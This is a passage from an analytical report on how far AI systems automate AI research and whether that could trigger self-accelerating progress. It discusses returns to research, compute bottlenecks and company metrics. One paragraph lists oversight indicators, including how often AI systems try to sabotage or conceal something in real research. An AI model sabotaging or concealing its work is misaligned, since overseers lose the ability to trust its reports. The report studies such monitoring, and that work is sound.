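This kind of slowdown would probably be hard to see at first. Epoch AI expects that if growth in companies' total compute slowed, they could give training a larger share of it and keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If growth in training compute slows to 1.5-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, effective compute will grow 4.5-fold a year. It would still double more than half as often as before, because most of the remaining growth would come from better algorithms.

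Whitfill and colleagues explain why efficiency might not keep improving as before. The experiments that lead to better algorithms also need computing. Their model has the same kind of equation as MacAskill and Moorhouse's, but with experimental compute in place of researchers. In the long run this gives:

growth rate of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra experimental compute, and β is defined as before. If companies keep the same split of compute between training and experiments, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of efficiency, so the time horizon grows half as fast.

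The table applies this to the example. The last column relies on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the ECI, and on the assumption that an equivalent gain from better algorithms adds the same amount.

| Yearly growth | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 17 |
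| Only computing slows | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 10 |
| Efficiency slows in proportion | 1.5-fold | 1.35-fold | 2-fold | 5 |

The first row is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has observed. In the third row, a time horizon that used to double every seven months would take more than two years to double.

When Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to OpenAI's projections, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay grows from four years to seven if the systems must succeed 80 percent of the time. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after growth in computing slows. The dates assume that time horizons double every seven months, and the faster pace since 2024 would bring them forward.

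Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of their model against two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in how much computing went into them. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with computing over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off somewhat at the top. Allowing for this makes the delays longer. The results barely change if human researchers are given a role in finding algorithms. Halving the growth of computing then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

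But the model assumes that extra research labour, whether human or AI, cannot make up for missing computing, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on computing to slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because more investment in algorithms would partly compensate.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give a different reason why efficiency gains could slow along with growth in computing. They trained small language models with and without important inventions from the past decade and measured how much each one reduced the computing needed. Most reduced it by about the same proportion at every model size, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

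The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the computing that an older design, the LSTM, needed to reach a modest level of performance, and only one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to an early Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by better balancing model size against the amount of training text, and this gain also grows with scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, counting each doubling of efficiency equally.

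If this is right, algorithms can seem to improve every year without anyone inventing anything. A modern model's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year because developers keep training with more computing power, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer does not grow. Once computing power stopped growing, the gains that come from this growth would stop too, and researchers might overlook inventions that work well only at large scale.

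The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The work also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and accounts for a 3,360-fold improvement, whereas an earlier study estimated 22,000-fold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, but suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more computing power each year. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work better in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

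This disagreement matters for MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast. They already project that growth in effective compute will slow to fivefold a year in the decade after 2025, for a total increase of about ten-million-fold. Under the table's second row, the increase over ten years would be not much smaller, at more than three-million-fold. Under the third row, it would be only about a thousandfold. In that case, AI would probably have to match human researchers before growth in computing slowed, or soon afterwards, for the century in a decade to begin roughly on their schedule.

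## How much AI research do AI systems already do, and has it sped up AI progress?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic and, by the company's own count, lead about a quarter of its AI research and development. But the public evidence does not show that AI progress has sped up as a result. An AI system that writes most of a company's code may still be unable to finish a research project alone. Even if it can finish many tasks alone, it may make each researcher only somewhat more productive, and more productive researchers may still have to wait for chips.

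Most of the figures come from the AI companies, which have the best data but also sell the systems they are measuring.

### Who writes the code

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs itself. The 80 percent figure counts lines of production code, while a figure of 90 percent or more that Anthropic's leaders have also given includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure may be too low, because some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools.

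Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but as with AlphaFold's protein structures, hardly anyone would have paid for that much human work.

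### What AI can do from a single instruction

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

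Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. At level 5, Claude would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, so "leads" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The index can also rise faster than Claude's abilities, since a small improvement could move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time.

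In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The result is good evidence that Claude's role has grown, but the index does not measure how quickly the work gets done.

OpenAI made a similar announcement that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), claiming to have reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements. By mid-August, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day OpenAI's research staff worked.

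The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The newest systems may need less help than this six-month figure suggests. But OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote.

AI has made its largest gains on tasks with a fixed goal and a score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures are not real-world training speedups, because they depend heavily on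 how much the original code could be improved.

Anthropic also let a group of agents choose their own experiments on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

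### When there is no score to improve

Research often has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do without one. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not have looked up the answers or learned them in training.

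Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But nine of the eleven people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled those the original authors had started with.

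The agents made mistakes when those ideas ran into problems. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. With 110 hours left before its original deadline, it decided to write a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been trying to build could not exist. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

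AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise poor research, developers could use their judgments to train agents to do better research. But both papers were poor, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

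Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the design. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in software made for it, and saw most of the same failures. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. The failures may not be permanent, since earlier trial runs without extended reasoning had produced worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

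These results are consistent with Anthropic's. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. One of these tasks was to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Nobody knew the cause at the start, but it was easy to tell when the crashes had stopped, much easier than telling whether an idea about model personas is worth another month's work.

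Anthropic has also tested research judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time, so such advice is useful mainly to researchers who already suspect they have gone wrong.

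How much this matters depends on what kind of work produces AI progress. Favaro and Clark argue that big new ideas come years apart, and that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If most of that work is incremental, AI could speed up progress a good deal even if it can't write a good NeurIPS paper.

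### From faster coding to faster research

Speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole project by less, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes five days instead of 50. The project then takes 55 days, making it about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

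The same calculation can be applied to Anthropic's index. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads had once taken 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, and everything else continued at its old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the total gain could well be larger.

The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When coding takes less work, they may run more experiments or try ideas that used to require too much programming. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing capacity had also grown, so the increase may not be due entirely to AI agents.

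In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they could produce with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

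Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Given the survey's weaknesses, the actual speedup could be larger or smaller than it suggested.

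### Has AI progress itself sped up?

More productive researchers find better algorithms sooner, but they do not make training compute grow faster. A rough calculation of how much higher productivity would speed up AI progress starts from the growth rates used earlier, 4.5-fold a year for training compute and threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency. It counts one researcher with doubled productivity as two researchers, and it uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of 0.75 for λ, which allows for duplicated work.

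| Output per researcher | Speed of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 1 | 3-fold | 17 |
| 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 5.6-fold | 21 |
| 4 times | 2.8 times | 22-fold | 30 |

A tenfold gain in coding speed would therefore raise the pace of AI progress by about a quarter. The real effect could be smaller, because the calculation assumes that researchers have enough computing power to test all their extra ideas. It could be larger if speeding up researchers leads to less duplicated work than adding more of them. The calculation also doesn't show whether these gains would keep leading to further gains.

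The best ECI scores began to rise faster in 2024. AI-written code cannot have caused much of that change, at least at Anthropic, where AI wrote only a few percent of the code until early 2025. AI's share of the code there has since passed 80 percent, and Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the best scores are rising have stayed at 14 or 15 points a year.

Favaro and Clark say that AI progress is accelerating, citing a time horizon that now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. But the faster trend in METR's data also begins in 2024, before most of the automation, so better training methods are again the more likely explanation.

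A fourfold gain in productivity across the industry would probably show up in the ECI once it had lasted long enough to affect released models. It might not have lasted that long by October 2026, because Anthropic's poll dates from March and developing a model takes many months. A 1.8-fold gain would add only about four points a year, which is easy to miss. AI may also have prevented a slowdown by supplying the extra research effort that companies need as new ideas get harder to find.

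*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 indicators that would make these questions easier to answer. The one that most directly measures the speed of AI progress is algorithmic efficiency, tracked from year to year. If automation is helping researchers find better algorithms, efficiency should grow faster than before, and the faster growth should last.

Other indicators would show how far automation has gone. Companies could give the same research tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams to see whether people still improve the results. They could also record how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ and what share of their research budget goes to computing instead of salaries. A rising share for computing might mean that AI is replacing people, but the share would also rise if a company trained larger models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues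 therefore recommend using the indicators together.

Several of the indicators concern oversight, because research could become too fast for people to check. They include how often AI takes part in major decisions, how many defects reviewers miss and how often AI systems try to sabotage or conceal something in real research.

Companies have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic disclosed that safety work received about 6 percent of its AI research computing in one week of July 2026, though a single week cannot show a trend. OpenAI's September figures cover agent use, experiments and success at tasks, but not algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures. According to Raj, Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key measures, which would reduce the need to rely on the company's own reporting.

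## When would automated AI research keep speeding itself up?

Automated AI research would keep speeding itself up if each improvement in AI software added enough research labour to make the next improvement arrive sooner. Better software lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. The returns to research effort, r, measures the balance between these two effects. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, provided that AI does all the research and nothing else holds progress back.

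Published estimates of r are mostly somewhat above 1, but they are so uncertain that r could be well below 1. People still do part of the research, and a rough calculation suggests that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

### More researchers against harder problems

Chan and colleagues model the improvement of AI software with this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

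A is the quality of the software, for example how efficiently it uses computing power, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. E is research effort, measured in researchers. Apart from a constant, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same equation for technology as a whole. λ again represents the effect of adding researchers, and β represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives their version, in which the growth rate of A equals E^λ ÷ A^β.

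While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If better software halves the computing an automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Chan and colleagues therefore set E equal to kA, where k is a constant, which turns the equation into:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is another constant. The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, defined as λ ÷ β, is above 1. The table shows what happens when λ is 1 and efficiency takes six months to double the first time.

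| r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | Progress slows |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Progress stays steady |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | Progress accelerates |

Researchers can estimate r from history without knowing λ and β separately. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β give an r of about 0.3. AI software would have to be much easier to improve than technology in general for the feedback to accelerate.

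### What the estimates of r rest on

It may well be easier. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down after full automation.

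Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. They compared this count with the growth in efficiency, for which they had only average rates over long periods. Such averages can hide changes in pace, including any acceleration from reasoning models.

Ho and Whitfill also tried figures for AI companies instead of counts of authors. In these figures, computing grows about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and efficiency threefold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of what goes into research, much past progress came from having more chips, and a company that multiplied only its researchers would get about a third of the return. They find that this correction brings r below 1. Whether research depends this heavily on extra computing is one of the main disputes about the feedback loop, and the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 don't account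 for that dependence.

### Seventeen months to tenfold speed

Chan and colleagues use these central estimates to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on the recent pace of software progress.

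| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 |

The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value shortly before the end of the ninth doubling, about 17 months after full automation. Progress that took a year at the starting rate would then take about five weeks.

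The value of λ in this calculation, 1.40, is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. In the usual version of the equation, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, λ is at most 1, to allow for duplicated work. If λ is 0.75 and r is still 1.4, reaching tenfold speed takes about 30 months instead of 17.

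The length of the first doubling matters as much. A doubling every 4.5 months is a little over sixfold growth a year, near the middle of the published estimates of algorithmic progress. With the older estimate of threefold growth a year, the same acceleration takes about 29 months. With both changes, it takes more than four years. So even if r is well above 1, the acceleration might be fairly slow for an industry that releases new models every few months.

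Chan and colleagues' calculation could also be too cautious, because it starts from the pace of software progress people have already achieved. A company that could suddenly run millions of automated researchers might start from a much faster pace.

### A large jump can fade

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation, but not how much faster research becomes when AI takes over from people. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate this initial speedup in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They think software progress would become between two and 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of eight. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that progress would then accelerate further, at least at first.

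Suppose instead that r is 0.7, λ is 0.75, and efficiency was tripling every year before full automation. The table shows how many years of progress at the old pace each year after full automation would bring if the supply of computing stayed fixed.

| Year after full automation | No initial speedup | Eightfold initial speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2nd | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 1.0 |

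With the eightfold speedup, about two and a half years of software progress would arrive in the first six months. During the third year, the pace would fall below its level before automation. An r below 1 is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the first six months would come close to an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense even though progress was slowing throughout.

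But software is only part of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to it, so they would count 3.8 years of software progress as 1.9 years of AI progress. They still conclude that AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before, averaged over a year, and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major new approach to building AI.

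All of these figures rest on the assumption that research goes from human to automated all at once. If automation arrives in stages, part of the speedup comes earlier and the jump at the end is smaller. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual transition and reached the same broad conclusion.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration while people still do some of the research. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of three of them to be greater than 1:

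- the return to research, which is how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort
- the response of research effort to AI capabilities
- the response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency

The return to research is again r, but research effort now includes computing as well as labour. In the simple model with full automation, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the other two elasticities multiply to 1 and only r matters. With people still involved, doubling efficiency might increase research effort much less.

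Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capabilities with the ECI, on which a 1 percent rise in effective compute adds about 0.065 points, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to increase Anthropic's research effort by about 15 percent.

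Almost no direct evidence shows how much research effort a point adds. Cunningham and colleagues start from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. They assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought no clear gain and spread the fourfold gain over the 16 points between that model and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 percent a point. At this rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it, so acceleration would not sustain itself.

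The comparison of 9 percent with 15 percent depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Assumption | Gain per ECI point needed | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Staff are twice as productive instead of four times | 15% | 4% |
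| Human labour is only a third of research inputs | 15% | 3% |

The tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the existing estimates, would reverse the result. But they think the fourfold gain in staff productivity is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to two times. The last row matters most. Staff are only one of the inputs to research, so a fourfold gain in their productivity produces less than a fourfold gain in research. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort depends on each input in proportion to its cost, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only about 60 percent. Even with tenfold algorithmic progress, the loop would then be less than half as strong as it needs to be.

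Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that does not rely on surveys. Studies of how developers can trade training costs against running costs suggest that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies of a model. This helps only the part of research that AI does, so the effect must be multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be just over half at the 35 percent figure and practically the whole budget at the 16 percent figure. The studies are old, and companies do not publish the share. The share is probably still small, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

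An average since early 2025 also hides any recent change. If the first eight of the 16 points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last eight brought the total gain to fourfold, each of the later points raised productivity by about 13 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to keep rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

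Their appendix adds a loop that could close part of the gap. AI can find ways to make models cheaper to run, which allows for more AI researchers, who can then improve training as well. METR's experiments suggest that this loop is weak for now. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training people had already optimised heavily. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, though this result comes from a single run on one task. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. Loops through the wider economy, in which AI revenue pays for more chips, could also help but would take longer.

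### Acceleration in some abilities but not others

Even if the condition held, the acceleration might cover only the narrow capabilities that the feedback depends on. For the broad capabilities that matter to the economy, Cunningham and colleagues add another term to the condition. This term measures whether efficiency gains are becoming more or less useful.

Suppose algorithms begin to improve twice as fast, but each doubling of efficiency adds only half as much to broad capabilities as it used to. Broad capabilities then improve at the same rate as before. This could happen if additional effective compute lets AI surpass people at optimising code but not at work with little training data. Mathematics and software might then advance rapidly while messier work changed slowly.

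Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the effect of efficiency gains has not been shrinking, because ECI scores have risen by nearly the same amount each time computing is multiplied by a given factor. But most of the tests behind the index have answers that a computer can check, so this trend may be weak evidence about broad capabilities. Progress on narrow tasks could also lead to broader progress. For example, an AI system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

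Acceleration can also be temporary. Training a model involves many processes, and AI will probably be better at improving some than others. Suppose a company uses 90 percent of its training compute on a process that AI can improve and 10 percent on one that it can't. The first process doubles in efficiency in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long, as in the 17-month calculation. Overall progress then speeds up by about a quarter over roughly ten months. By 14 months, progress is back to its original pace because the other process now uses most of the compute. The total gain can never exceed tenfold, however efficient the first process becomes.

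Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are quite likely. They can also occur when there is little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already uses half of their capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. Spurts are most likely where checking results takes little compute, such as in making models run faster. They are less likely in the design of new architectures, where a fair test may require an expensive training run. From inside a company, the first months of a spurt could look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

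### How long does one trip around the loop take?

Taken literally, the equation predicts infinite efficiency on a definite date if r is above 1. With Chan and colleagues' values, that date is 19 months after full automation and less than two months after progress reaches tenfold speed. Nobody expects this to happen. A model can still be useful before it breaks down, but Ord argues that this one omits a limit that could matter much earlier.

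The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain in efficiency instantly helped produce the next. In practice, feedback comes in steps, because researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If each generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one.

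For growth to reach infinity, the generation time must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. They fit if each generation takes half as long as the last, but not if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, because the total then grows without limit. Ord proves that in the first case even a constant improvement in each generation is enough to reach infinity, while in the second case no finite improvements are enough, however large.

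The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a version of the first case in 1985. If AI researchers ran on the chips they were improving, and the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months. Chip speed would become infinite after four years, provided that the researchers' thinking was the only thing that took time.

The doubling time of AI efficiency can keep falling without efficiency ever becoming infinite. Suppose every generation takes three months, and the first multiplies AI's efficiency by two, the next by four and the one after that by 16. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks to three weeks, but even if this pattern continues, efficiency is still finite on every date. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a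 finite time.

This changes the 17-month calculation well before anything becomes infinite. The third doubling takes 2.6 months, already less than many training runs, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If software improvements increased the research workforce only once every three months, reaching tenfold speed would take about three years under the same equation. The true figure is probably between the two. Companies can use some improvements at once, such as a more efficient way to run an existing model. Davidson and Houlden also model a case in which developers use part of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

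Ord expects generation times to fall until they reach a minimum. Changes to the software around a model take seconds, but he thinks they would soon stop producing gains if the model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up while generation times were falling, then grow exponentially at a rate set by how fast machines work, and level off as the software approached some limit.

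Ord's argument rules out infinite growth, but the middle phase could still be dangerously fast. If AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of advances.

Whether growth has an infinite end point depends on the whole future course of the process, so an r above 1 over the past few years is only weak evidence that it does. Some measures can even go to infinity harmlessly. For example, an AI system would have an infinite time horizon if it never failed at the kind of task in METR's tests, but it could still be poor at other kinds of work. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

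### Why r could be higher or lower

Both the 17-month calculation and the comparison of 15 percent with 9 percent depend on the return to research, and Chan and colleagues give reasons why existing estimates of that return could be too high or too low.

The estimates of r come from years when computing grew very quickly. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that some improvements worked only because training runs were growing. If so, part of the progress credited to researchers came from having more chips, and r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

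The estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how much models cost to run. Under the less favourable rule that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention, training efficiency must rise fourfold to halve that cost. Research effort would then grow only with the square root of A, and progress would accelerate only if r were above 2, which is higher than all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. This case is pessimistic because developers can also reduce running costs directly.

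Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining, not later training or better tools. They also count researchers without accounting for how good they are. If one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot, more capable AI could add much more to research than the equation assumes.

Counting authors could bias estimates of r either way. If the number of authors in a subfield doubles while efficiency quadruples, r appears to be 2. But if many of the ideas came from a neighbouring field whose numbers had quadrupled, the true value would be closer to 1. If the neighbouring field had grown more slowly than the subfield, the true value would be above 2.

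The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant. It must eventually fall below 1, because software cannot improve forever on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that after full automation, software efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and ten million billion. The nine doublings in the 17-month calculation amount to only a 512-fold increase, so on this estimate the limits of software would not stop progress from reaching tenfold speed. A more immediate worry, which also applies to MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, is that the equation may not hold for such a sudden increase in research effort.

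More historical data of the same kind would not settle these questions. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring separately how much progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper approach, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

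## What could stop the feedback loop inside AI research?

A software-only acceleration could stall because automated researchers lack the computing power to test their ideas, because some work takes a fixed amount of time, or because people still have to do part of the research. The shortage of computing power is the most serious limit, since it could prevent a lasting acceleration even if AI does all the research, but the main attempt to measure this limit produced two opposite results.

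### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Automated researchers need chips for experiments as well as the chips they run on. A larger workforce might get by with fewer experiments by designing them more carefully and rejecting bad ideas in advance. But if the only way to judge an idea is to try it, most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If researchers' salaries doubled relative to the price of computing, a company with an elasticity of 2 would use four times as much computing per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would use 1.4 times as much, and with an elasticity of zero it would not change the mix.

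The elasticity also determines how much adding researchers increases research effort when experimental compute stays fixed. The table shows total research effort as a multiple of its starting level, for a company where researchers and compute start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
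| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

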